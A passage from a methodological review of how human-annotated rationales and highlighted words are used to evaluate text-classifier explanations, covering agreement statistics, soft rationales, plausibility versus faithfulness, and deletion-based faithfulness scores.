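Here w is the half-width of the 95 per cent interval. For w = 0.05, an observed agreement (p_o) of 0.92 and balanced answers (p_e = 0.5), the formula gives about 450 samples. With p_e at 0.73, as for the original IMDB highlights alone, it gives about 1,600. The corrected formula of Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt reduces that to about 1,500. The number rises because kappa has 1 − p_e in its denominator, which magnifies any error in p_o. An error of one percentage point in p_o shifts kappa by 0.02 in the first case and by almost 0.04 in the second, and the required sample grows with the square of 1/(1 − p_e).

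An interval of plus or minus 0.05 around a kappa of 0.84 would not settle whether agreement is "almost perfect", because that label starts at 0.81 and the interval would start at 0.79. A study with balanced answers would need about 1,260 samples to raise the lower end to 0.81. For the original bAbI highlights, with expected agreement at 0.97 and one disagreement in 100, even an interval of plus or minus 0.05 would require more than 15,000 samples.

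Researchers who plan a sample size often aim only to show that kappa exceeds some minimum. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans of artificial joints, took its sample size of 59 scans from a published table. That number gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting a kappa above 0.50, if the true value is as high as the researchers assumed. With agreement like that on IMDB, 59 reviews would give an interval of about 0.70 to 0.98, which excludes 0.50 but spans three of McHugh's bands.

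Simply adding more texts is an inefficient way to learn about rare answers. If annotators reject 5 per cent of highlights, a study needs 1,000 texts to collect about 50 rejections from each person. Researchers could instead pick more texts where the highlights look doubtful, for instance because two scoring methods chose different words. They would learn more per judgement, but the resulting kappa would measure agreement on that selection, not on the highlights users ordinarily see.

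## Why do people disagree about which words matter?

Annotators who mark the words themselves have to decide about every word in the text, whereas those who judge a ready-made highlight give one answer. In the study by Sen and colleagues, people's labels for 50-word restaurant reviews matched the reviewer's star rating 96 per cent of the time, so they rarely disagreed about the label. They disagreed much more about the words. Each of the three annotators marked 10 to 12 words on average, but only 5 words were marked by all three, while 22 were marked by at least one. These averages imply that about 15 of the 22 words were marked by only one annotator each, give or take three because of rounding.

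### Three scores for one pair of annotators

Suppose two annotators, A and B, mark the reasons for a negative label in a ten-word review: "The food was not good and the service was terrible." A marks "not good" and "terrible". B marks "was not good" and "the service was terrible". A has marked three words, and B has marked seven, including all three of A's.

Token F1 is the same measure that researchers use to compare a model's words with a person's. With two people it reduces to

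F1 = 2 × shared words / (A's words + B's words) = 6 / 10 = 0.60

Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of words both annotators marked divided by the number that either marked, which here is 3/7, or 0.43. For a single text, F1 = 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), so the two measures always rank pairs of annotators in the same order.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets with human rationales, applies IOU to spans instead. A span is an unbroken run of marked words, and two spans match if their IOU is above 0.5. "Not good" and "was not good" match because they share two words out of three, but "terrible" and "the service was terrible" share only one out of four. Each annotator therefore has one matching span out of two, for a span-level F1 of 0.50. If spans had to be identical, which James describes as the usual practice for span labelling, the score would be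 0.

For Krippendorff's alpha, each word is an item with two possible answers, marked or unmarked. A and B disagree on four of the ten words, so the observed disagreement is 0.40. Their pooled answers are 10 "marked" and 10 "unmarked":

D_e = 2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19) = 0.526

α = 1 − 0.40 / 0.526 = 0.24

Alpha is so much lower because B marked most of the sentence and would have matched many of A's words by chance. Token F1 doesn't correct for this. If B had marked all ten words, F1 would still be 0.46, but alpha would be −0.46.

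### Long texts and linked words

Now suppose the review goes on for another 40 words about the car park, and neither annotator marks any of them.

| Measure | 10 words | 50 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Span-level F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Observed agreement | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Alpha | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

A and B have marked the same words as before, but alpha has more than doubled. Both left every word about the car park unmarked, and each of those words counts as another agreement. If observed agreement had stayed the same, the larger share of unmarked words would have lowered alpha. As the unmarked stretch grows, alpha approaches token F1. Two people who each mark a few random words in a long text will hardly ever pick the same ones, so there is almost no chance agreement on marked words to subtract.

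I doubt that an annotator who skims past forty words about the car park decides separately not to mark each one. But alpha counts each word as a separate decision, so alpha values for short posts and long reviews are not comparable, even if people disagree about the important passages to the same extent.

Annotators don't decide on each word in a span separately either. B made one decision to mark "the service was terrible", and it accounts for three of the four disagreements. This matters most for the confidence interval. A hundred reviews of 200 words contain 20,000 words, and a formula that treats them as independent items gives an interval about 14 times narrower than one based on 100 items. The right width is somewhere between the two, and researchers can estimate it by resampling whole reviews, which keeps each review's words together. James also describes a measure called gamma, which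 pairs up the annotators' spans before correcting for chance but takes a lot of computation.

### Published agreement on marked words

DeYoung and colleagues report Cohen's kappa for six of their seven datasets and conclude that agreement is "substantial or better" on all of them.

| Dataset | Task | Kappa | Documents | Each person compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Checking claims | 0.85 | 24 | Existing rationales |
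| e-SNLI | Relating two sentences | 0.74 | 9,807 | Majority of three |
| MultiRC | Questions on a passage | 0.73 | 99 | Existing rationales |
| Movie Reviews | Sentiment | 0.71 | 96 | Majority of two |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | 0.62 | 100 | Existing rationales |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 0.62 | 199 | Majority of three |

None of these scores is a kappa between two people who marked the same text independently. In three of the datasets, the researchers compared each annotator with a majority that included that annotator's own marks, which can raise the score a great deal. If three people tossed a coin for every word, each would match their majority on 75 per cent of the words, giving a kappa of 0.50.

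The film reviews had two annotators, so a word had a majority only if both marked it, and each annotator necessarily marked all the majority words. That would explain why the average recall is 0.99 while precision is only 0.69. The published F1 is 0.80, but if this reading is right, comparing the two annotators directly would give an F1 of at most about 0.69.

The marking rules also affect the agreement figures. In most of the collection, people marked whole sentences, which leaves little room to disagree about where a span ends. In e-SNLI, annotators could not mark anything in the first sentence of a pair labelled "neutral", so they automatically agreed on every word in it.

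More recent figures come from hate speech. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, give these alphas for two datasets:

| Dataset | Annotators per text | Labels | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (English posts) | 3 crowd workers | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain (Portuguese comments) | 2 experts | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The alphas do not establish that people agree more on words than on labels in English and less in Portuguese, because the label alpha has one item per text and the rationale alpha presumably has one per word. HateXplain also has rationales only for posts that most annotators had already called hateful or offensive, which leaves out many of the posts that divided them. The two datasets also differ in language, number of possible labels and source of texts, so comparing them cannot show that experts agree more than crowd workers.

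Muscato and colleagues also report average IOUs between annotators of 0.35 and 0.67. Their paper names the Portuguese dataset for both figures, but the lower one is presumably for HateXplain. If so, two people who marked the same English post shared, on average, only about a third of the words either had marked.

Mihaila gives a different figure for HateXplain's rationales, an alpha of 0.46, and attributes it to the paper that introduced the dataset. That figure is almost certainly agreement on labels. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) reports it just after explaining how three annotators classified each post, and before giving statistics on marked words, which don't include agreement. The paper also calls 0.46 much higher than the agreement in earlier hate speech datasets, and at least one of the two it cites has no rationales, according to its own comparison table. Mihaila's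 apparent contrast between 0.46 for free marking and 0.84 for checking a language model's marks therefore does not compare like with like. The 0.49 from Muscato and colleagues is the better figure for marked words.

The two alpha values for the labels, 0.46 and 0.42, may both be right. The three annotators chose three different labels on 919 of the 20,148 posts, and Mathew and colleagues dropped those posts from their analysis. By a rough calculation from the published label counts, dropping them would raise an alpha of 0.42 to about 0.46. This could explain the difference, though neither paper gives this explanation.

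### Where the differences come from

Texts often give the same reason more than once. If a review calls the film "terrible" and the acting "lame", either word is enough for a negative label, and one person may stop at the first while another marks both. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence for the label, from comprehensive ones, which contain all of it. The original marks on their film reviews were not necessarily comprehensive, so they had people mark part of the dataset again. Longer texts also give people more words to choose from. Sen and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of people, measured by AUC, fell from about 0.74 on 50-word reviews to 0.70 on 200-word ones, partly, they suggest, because long reviews contain more conflicting opinions.

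Other differences, including most of those between A and B, are only about where a span begins and ends. In an extreme case from Sen and colleagues, one annotator marked single words with a strong sentiment and another sometimes marked entire sentences.

People can also reach the same label for different reasons. Given the invented pair "A man sleeps on a bench" and "A woman is running", two annotators might both choose contradiction, one because of "man" and "woman" and the other because of "sleeps" and "running". Agreeing on which words matter is harder still when the meaning is implied. Muscato and colleagues showed five people a post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, which said they could now bring sandwiches "like real women". The insult relies on a stereotype that no single word states. The model had highlighted seven words or phrases, including "joining", "bring" and "real". Asked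 to rate how much sense the highlighting made on a scale from 1 to 5, two people gave it 4 and the others gave it 3, 2 and 1.

An annotator's background can affect both the label they choose and the words they highlight. Mathew and colleagues point out that some African Americans use a racial slur among themselves as an everyday word. A reader who knows that usage might leave the word unmarked in a friendly message, while another reader might mark it immediately. James cites research that found large differences between countries in how people label English hate speech. That research is about labels, but people who disagree on whether a post is hateful will probably also disagree on which words make it so.

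Unclear instructions produce disagreements that look much the same. In mixed reviews, some of Sen and colleagues' annotators marked evidence for any sentiment, and others only for the prevailing one. The instruction to "Highlight the words that are indicative of the chosen sentiment" seems to fit the second approach, but evidently not everyone read it that way. Mathew and colleagues describe their annotators' task both as marking the basis for the annotator's own labelling decision and as marking what could justify the final class. These tasks differ for an annotator whom the majority outvoted. If she had called a post offensive and the final class was "hateful", she would have to choose between marking her own reasons and other people's.

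Finally, some annotators are careless. Sen and colleagues worried about this because their workers earned more by finishing more tasks. They were reassured because workers spent longer on 100-word reviews than on 50-word ones (70 seconds against 44) and marked more words (13 against 9). This makes random clicking unlikely, but someone who marked only the obvious words would show the same pattern. Carelessness also doesn't always lower agreement. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. In HateXplain, three words, two of them slurs, appear in the rationales of 30 per cent of hateful posts, so annotators who marked only the slur would often agree.

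It is hard to say how common such mistakes are. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts on which a model had disagreed with the official label, and found 335 of the labels problematic, or 17 per cent of the test set. But they reviewed only posts where the model disagreed, without a comparison group, and some of the problems they counted were inconsistencies over the line between "offensive" and "hateful", on which reasonable people differ. They also did not review the marked words.

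Of these causes, only carelessness is clearly the annotator's error, and unclear instructions are the researcher's error. Where a marked span should start and end is a matter of convention. A rule such as "mark the fewest words that still make sense" would settle most disagreements about this, but nobody is wrong before the rule exists. When the evidence is redundant, or annotators have different reasons or backgrounds, both sets of marks can be right.

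Researchers can't tell from the marks alone why annotators disagree, but they can ask the annotators to explain their choices, or have them mark some of the same texts again a few weeks later. An annotator who marks different words the second time was probably careless or thought either choice would do, while one who makes the same unusual choice twice probably has a reason for it.

### Majority vote or the whole spread?

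To train or test a model on these marks, a researcher has to combine them, usually by a majority vote that keeps a word if more than half of the annotators marked it. On Sen and colleagues' 50-word reviews, this would keep about 7 of the 22 marked words. The vote removes most careless marks, but also most legitimate ones that only one person made.

The alternative is a soft rationale, which gives each word a weight equal to the share of annotators who marked it. Mathew and colleagues did something similar in 2020. They averaged the annotators' marks, converted the averages into weights with softmax, and trained models to match their attention to those weights. Because softmax alone would have made the weights fairly even, they added a parameter that sharpens the contrast. Without it, in a 23-word post where all annotators mark the same five words, each marked word would get 0.09 and each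 unmarked one 0.03. The training raised a recurrent network's token F1 against human marks from 0.37 to 0.51, but lowered BERT's from 0.50 to 0.41.

Muscato and colleagues compared the two approaches more systematically. They took two existing methods for training BERT-type models on human rationales. One, SRA, trains the model to predict the label and match its attention to the marked words at the same time. The other, MRP, first trains the model to predict hidden parts of the rationale and then trains it on the labels. For each method, they tried several ways of combining the annotators' answers:

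- the majority label with the majority's words
- the majority label with every word that any annotator marked, or with randomly sampled words
- the full split of labels, such as two-thirds "hateful" and one-third "offensive", with soft rationales.

The table gives the results for SRA. "Distance" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the annotators' split of labels. It is 0 when the two are identical. The soft versions differ in the formula for the penalty that training is meant to reduce.

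| Dataset | Trained on | Accuracy | Distance | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Majority | 0.696 | 0.180 | 0.651 |
| HateXplain | Spread, KL penalty | 0.684 | 0.120 | 0.681 |
| HateXplain | Spread, soft loss | 0.687 | 0.118 | 0.474 |
| HateBRXplain | Majority | 0.904 | 0.061 | 0.745 |
| HateBRXplain | Spread, KL penalty | 0.909 | 0.048 | 0.655 |
| HateBRXplain | Spread, soft loss | 0.896 | 0.049 | 0.322 |

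Keeping the spread brought SRA's probabilities closer to the annotators' split on both datasets and barely reduced accuracy. The effect on the highlighted words was much less consistent. Token F1 rose slightly in one of the four comparisons and fell in the other three. Token F1 may be an unfair test because it requires a yes or no for each word, but a measure designed for graded weights also rose in only one of the four. With MRP, keeping the spread moved the probabilities further from the annotators' split, increasing the distance from 0.125 to 0.139 on HateXplain and from 0.056 to at least 0.064 on HateBRXplain.

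Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer representations do better on both kinds of measure. That seems too strong for these results. The best span-level score on HateXplain, 0.557, came from a model trained on the randomly sampled words. The paper doesn't explain whether the sample came from the whole post or only from words that someone had marked. If it came from the whole post, the score would be weak evidence about the value of human marks.

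One of their examples shows how soft training can both help and hurt. Three people labelled a post that calls supporters of immigration "idiot liberal progressives". Two chose "hateful". The third chose "offensive" and was the only one to mark the word "idiot". The model trained on majorities highlighted exactly the six words that at least two people had marked. The soft model highlighted all nine that anyone had marked, including "idiot", so it preserved the third person's reason. But it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7, although two of the three people had chosen "hateful".

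The experiment covers two hate speech datasets and models the size of BERT, which has 110 million parameters and is very small by current standards. Muscato and colleagues leave larger language models to future work. They also used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two between versions could be due to chance in training.

Two or three annotators are also very few for estimating how much readers differ. If a third of all readers would mark a certain word, there is a 30 per cent chance that none of three annotators marks it, which gives it a soft weight of zero. There is a 26 per cent chance that at least two mark it, and it then counts as settled evidence under a majority vote. Soft rationales also include careless marks, and with three annotators a single careless person contributes a third of the weight.

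## Can human judgement show what the model used?

A kappa of 0.84 is evidence of reliability, which is how consistently annotators give the same answers to the same items. It doesn't establish validity, which is whether the answers measure what the study says they measure. Artstein and Poesio regard reliability as a precondition for validity, because if annotators contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the annotation scheme doesn't suit the data. But they warn that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and advises researchers to publish evidence of validity alongside agreement scores, such as a comparison with an external reference.

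Even without a shared prejudice, annotators can agree on highlighted words just because they read English in the same way, and learn nothing about the model. Suppose two classifiers both call a review negative, and the software highlights "terrible", "lame" and "bad" for both. One classifier relied on those words and the other on the length of the review. The annotators would see the same display and presumably give the same answers. Over many such reviews, kappa would be the same for both classifiers, although the highlights would be accurate for only one. Checking the highlights would require evidence from the classifier itself, such as whether its output changes when someone deletes "terrible".

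### The argument from what annotators see

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument for keeping annotators' verdicts out of tests of faithfulness has five steps:

1. Faithfulness concerns the process that produced the model's prediction.
2. Annotators see the text, the highlighted words and usually the label, but not that process.
3. They can't fill the gap from their own knowledge, because people who understood the process wouldn't need an explanation.
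4. They therefore compare the highlighted words with the words that a person would use or find convincing.
5. This comparison measures plausibility.

Annotators can't see the model's process, and an experiment on how people read highlights gives some support to Jacovi and Goldberg's answer about what they do instead. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word shaded in a lighter or darker red. For one word in each sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been "to the model". The researchers had assigned the shades at random, without using a model.

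The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly read the display as intended. But at the same shade, they gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. The researchers think people partly answered an easier question, which words would matter to them, instead of which words mattered to the model. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would be important. The effect of sentiment may be weak, since it was not significant when the team repeated the study with importance scores from a real classifier. However, these workers only had to report the importance that the colour showed. Annotators who must decide whether words justify a label have no such guide and probably rely more on their own opinions.

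Readers also misjudge highlights for reasons unrelated to meaning. In the same experiment, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually during the session. Word length affected ratings in all three of the team's studies, including one in German, but the effect disappeared when the team showed importance as bars instead of colours.

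Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found the effect of word length again with sentences from Wikipedia, and also found that the shade of one word affects how people rate the next. When the shades were random, a dark "New" could raise the rating of "York", while a dark neighbour outside the phrase tended to lower it. The pattern was different with SHAP scores, and the researchers claim only that such effects exist in one common setting. That is enough to show that a perfectly faithful highlight can still give people a wrong idea of what the model used.

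### Correct labels and useful heat maps

Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude gold labels, the labels people have assigned as correct, from tests of faithfulness. An explanation should account for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a test that relies on gold labels brings in people's ideas of what the model ought to do. If "too bad" leads a classifier to call the "great movie" review negative, a highlight on "too bad" is faithful but would score zero against a reader who marked "great". Researchers can avoid this mismatch by evaluating only correct predictions, as Mihaila did, but then they need gold labels to choose the texts.

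Jacovi and Goldberg are equally wary of testing faithfulness by whether explanations help people make better decisions. They imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly, and a user with no time to read them must keep or reverse each label. Without the heat map, she would do best to keep them all and get 80 right. With it, she could learn to reverse the label whenever punctuation was highlighted and get all 100 right, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore treats utility, or how far an explanation helps users reach their goals, as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

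Nobody could build this heat map without already knowing which predictions were wrong. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between plausible highlights and correct predictions would help users to some extent. Vashishth and colleagues' results show such a correlation. With the original weights, annotators accepted the highlighted words for 87 per cent of the correct IMDB predictions and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. Someone who trusted only the predictions with acceptable highlights would have been right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for all the predictions. This estimate is rough because the classifier made only nine mistakes. The gain doesn't depend on whether the classifier used the highlighted words.

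### Plausible, faithful, both or neither

A highlight can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives a made-up film review as an example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A classifier that has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews wrongly labels this one negative, and replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the label to positive. If a second classifier labels the review negative because of "disappointed", highlighting that word is plausible for both classifiers but faithful only for the second. Highlighting "Iran" is faithful only for the first and plausible for neither.

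| The classifier relied on | Highlighted word | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "disappointed" | "disappointed" | Yes | Yes |
| "Iran" | "disappointed" | Yes | No |
| "Iran" | "Iran" | No | Yes |
| "disappointed" | "of" | No | No |

Whenever "disappointed" is highlighted, annotators see the same review, word and label, whichever classifier made the prediction, so they can't tell whether the highlight is faithful. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" does show the difference, because it changes the label for only one of the classifiers. If "Iran" is highlighted for that classifier, annotators will probably reject it, since a film's subject is no reason to call the film bad, even though the highlight would accurately show what the classifier used.

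The mismatch between "Iran" and "disappointed" could arise in a common design for explainable classifiers. One component, the selector, picks some words and passes them to another, the predictor, which computes the label from those words alone. Researchers often call the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor received nothing else. But if the developers trained the selector to pick words that people would mark, it could pick "disappointed" only in reviews that it had already classed as "negative" because of "Iran". The highlight would then be faithful to the predictor but not to the whole system, which anyone who wanted to challenge the label would need to know about.

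A system can also use the highlighted words in a way that no reader would guess. The selector might highlight words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, and the predictor could then predict the label from their position. To test this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict the decisions of several such systems from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On IMDB it was right 69 per cent of the time for one system and 54 per cent for another, where chance would give 50. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictors used position. But if they did, annotators who judged the words couldn't tell.

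Real classifiers will often fall between the rows of the table, for instance by relying mostly on "disappointed" and a little on "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. Plausibility cannot replace that measurement. In experiments with planted shortcuts, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that fidelity, a measure of faithfulness based on altering the input, could not be inferred from plausibility.

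### Controls, predictions and experts

In the study by Vashishth and colleagues, annotators accepted the permuted highlights less often. This shows only that they noticed the difference between the words, so it does not connect their verdicts to the model. Permuting affected the model by lowering its accuracy, which the researchers could measure without any annotators.

A more informative control would replace the classifier's trained weights with random ones and generate the highlights again. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites work by Adebayo and colleagues, who showed that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after this change. If annotators found the new highlights just as convincing, the plausibility of the original ones could not be due to anything the classifier had learned. If they found the new ones less convincing,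 the original highlights would depend on the training, but they might still not be the words that the classifier used.

People can contribute more if they predict the model's behaviour instead of judging its highlights. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. For example, an observer could be asked whether the film review's label will change when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran". Someone who had seen "Iran" highlighted should answer better than someone who had seen "disappointed" highlighted, while Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat map would not help. The answers could then be checked against the classifier's actual output.

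Some evidence from image classifiers suggests that such a test can expose an uninformative explanation. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), some participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions using heat maps that contained no information about the classifier. They later predicted its decisions less accurately than people who had learned without any explanation. The test included no heat maps, so participants couldn't get the answers from them.

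These results are compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, which excludes only people's opinions on the quality of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also list forward simulation among the existing tests of faithfulness. People can therefore help to show what a model used, provided that the model's behaviour determines which answers are correct. Researchers still have to make sure that participants couldn't have guessed the answers from the text alone.

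Another suggestion is to recruit better judges. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson where a doctor would notice faulty reasoning. But the doctor's expertise is in medicine, so she can better judge whether the explanation makes medical sense, which is still plausibility. An engineer who knows the model is a harder case for Jacovi and Goldberg. If she has seen the label change when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran", she can correctly reject "disappointed" as the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg overlook this kind of partial knowledge when they claim that people who understood the model wouldn't need an explanation. But her verdict is reliable because of the test she ran. Without a test, knowing the model may not protect her much from error, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite a study by Kaur and colleagues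 in which even experts trusted explanations too readily.

Annotators can also help find faults, because a highlight that makes no sense to them may reveal a bad habit in the model. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known example in which a heat map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The researchers in that case concluded that the classifier was using the watermark as a shortcut. An evaluation that rewarded plausibility would have given this useful highlight a low score. The example therefore supports asking people which highlights look odd, but not preferring the methods whose highlights they accept.

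An odd highlight also doesn't prove that the model has a fault. Clark and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each had one, and in the third, none did. They then applied five highlighting methods to test photographs with and without the watermark. All five methods highlighted the watermark strongly, even for classifiers trained without watermarks. Whether the test photograph had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted that area, while the version used in training explained at most 3 per cent.

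Only the classifiers trained with more watermarks on dogs had learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. Someone who suspected a shortcut from the heat maps would have been right only about these classifiers. The other heat maps may still have been accurate. Classifiers trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half had the mark, so the mark may have influenced their output even though they hadn't learned it as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues tested only images, and highlighted words may behave differently. For both, the way to follow up an odd highlight is to change that part of the input and see whether the model's output changes.

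### When plausibility is the right goal

Plausibility is a sensible goal when readers want to learn about the text and don't need to know how the model works. A language teacher might use a classifier to find the words that make a review negative. Highlights on "terrible" and "lame" would be useful for the lesson even if the classifier based its label on the review's length.

Plausibility can also help to choose between highlights that have passed a test on the model. In the design that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, the classifier first labels the whole text. The software then looks for sets of words that the classifier gives the same label on their own, and chooses one that readers will find meaningful. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the label, but not that they determined it. If the classifier also outputs "negative" for "disappointed" alone, that word would pass the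 check even though "Iran" had determined the label in the full review.

Non-specialists also need explanations they can follow. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that language models could put technical explanations into plain words, provided someone checks that the models have not omitted or invented any causes. A model could also set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong for this use, because the doctor can check the evidence against the patient's records, however the model arrived at it.

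Their warning does apply when the reader's next step depends on what the model did. A developer who saw "disappointed" highlighted might add favourable reviews that contain mild complaints to the training data, and leave the association between "Iran" and bad reviews untouched. An auditor looking for bias against films about particular countries would find nothing suspicious in the highlight. Nor would the highlight show a film distributor who wanted to contest the label which word to object to. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give.

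In their later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer and not a property of the explanation. People explain things for many reasons, including to teach, to assign blame and to justify themselves. Someone justifying a decision benefits from being convincing, but the person who asked for the explanation usually wants to know how the decision was made. Developers build the same conflict into a system if they train it to match human rationales, because highlighting "disappointed" then gets a better training score than highlighting "Iran", whichever word determined the label. Jacovi and Goldberg liken the result to a lie rather than an innocent mistake, and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. The comparison is loose because a selector has no intention to deceive, though it still misleads the reader.

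Researchers can create this incentive without training anything, by trying several ways of scoring words and keeping the one whose highlights annotators accept most often. This selection favours a method that highlights "disappointed" over one that highlights "Iran", even for the classifier that relied on "Iran".

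## Do convincing words also drive the prediction?

Annotators can't tell whether "disappointed" or "Iran" led a classifier to call a film review negative, but a researcher can delete each word and run the classifier again. The usual scores for this test, which DeYoung and colleagues used in ERASER, are comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without R)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | R alone)

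Here x is the full text, R is the rationale and ŷ is the label that the model predicted from the full text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that label's probability when the highlighted words are removed, so a high value suggests that the model relied on them. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted words remain. A low value is better, despite the name, because it means that the highlighted words alone support the label almost as well as the full text does.

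Take Jacovi and Goldberg's made-up review again, with the classifier that calls it negative because of "Iran". The probabilities of "negative" below are invented.

| Highlighted word | Full review | Without the word | Word alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Iran" | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| "disappointed" | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Annotators would prefer "disappointed", but "Iran" has better sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Sufficiency is only weak evidence against "disappointed", because the classifier still outputs "negative" when given that word alone. Comprehensiveness is much stronger evidence, because deleting the word barely changes the output.

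A word can have low comprehensiveness even when the model used it. Suppose a classifier uses both "terrible" and "lame" to label a film review negative. Deleting either word might lower the probability of "negative" only from 0.95 to 0.93, a comprehensiveness of 0.02, because the other word is still there. Deleting both might lower it to 0.40, a comprehensiveness of 0.55.

Both scores also tend to favour long rationales. If the software highlighted the whole text, sufficiency would be a perfect 0. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) computed sufficiency for two versions of the human rationales in HateXplain, one with every word that any annotator had marked and one with only the words that all had marked. All four of their models scored better with the longer version. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the disputed words carry useful information, but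 the longer version also leaves more of the post intact.

### Deleting words leaves broken text

The main weakness of both scores is that deletion produces text unlike anything in the training data. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad". If the probability of "negative" changes, the cause may be the missing words or the unfamiliar form of the sentence.

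Removing words leaves unnatural text, which distorts sufficiency more than comprehensiveness when rationales are short. According to Kamp and colleagues, human rationales make up 19 per cent of the tokens in HateXplain on average, so keeping only the rationale removes about four-fifths of a post. They also tried masking, which replaces each removed word with a placeholder, and got similar scores. This doesn't show that either set of scores is right, because text full of placeholders is no more natural than text with words missing.

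A partial safeguard is to mask the same number of randomly chosen words and compare the results. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, using three language models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) to label how pairs of sentences relate. Masking random words changed 27 to 28 per cent of the predicted labels, while masking words chosen by two gradient-based methods changed 41 to 50 per cent. Without the figure for random words, a reader would overestimate how much the choice of words mattered.

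Soft masking is one proposed fix. Muscato and colleagues describe a version that shrinks each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input, instead of deleting the token. It multiplies the embedding by 1 − r_i to test comprehensiveness and by r_i to test sufficiency, where r_i is the token's importance between 0 and 1. If "great" had an importance of 0.28, the model would receive its embedding scaled to 72 per cent in the comprehensiveness test and 28 per cent in the sufficiency test.

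This spares researchers from deciding how many words count as highlighted, but models aren't trained on fractions of words either, such as 72 per cent of "great". The soft scores also don't track the ordinary ones closely. Across the roughly ten model versions that Muscato and colleagues trained for each dataset, the correlation between ordinary and soft comprehensiveness was 0.41 on HateXplain and 0.01 on HateBRXplain. For sufficiency it was negative on both, at −0.46 and −0.21. Ten versions are too few for precise correlations, but two measures of the same property should agree more closely than this.

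A second repair is to replace words instead of deleting them. Mihaila and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps with words that fit the sentence. Half the replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's label and half to change it. They create 20 variants of each text, run the classifier on them and fit a simple linear model to the results. The model's weights serve as importance scores.

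A fluent replacement can itself affect the prediction. If someone replaces "terrible" with "great" and the label changes to "positive", the classifier may have ignored "terrible" and reacted to "great". A neutral replacement, such as "long", would better test whether "terrible" mattered.

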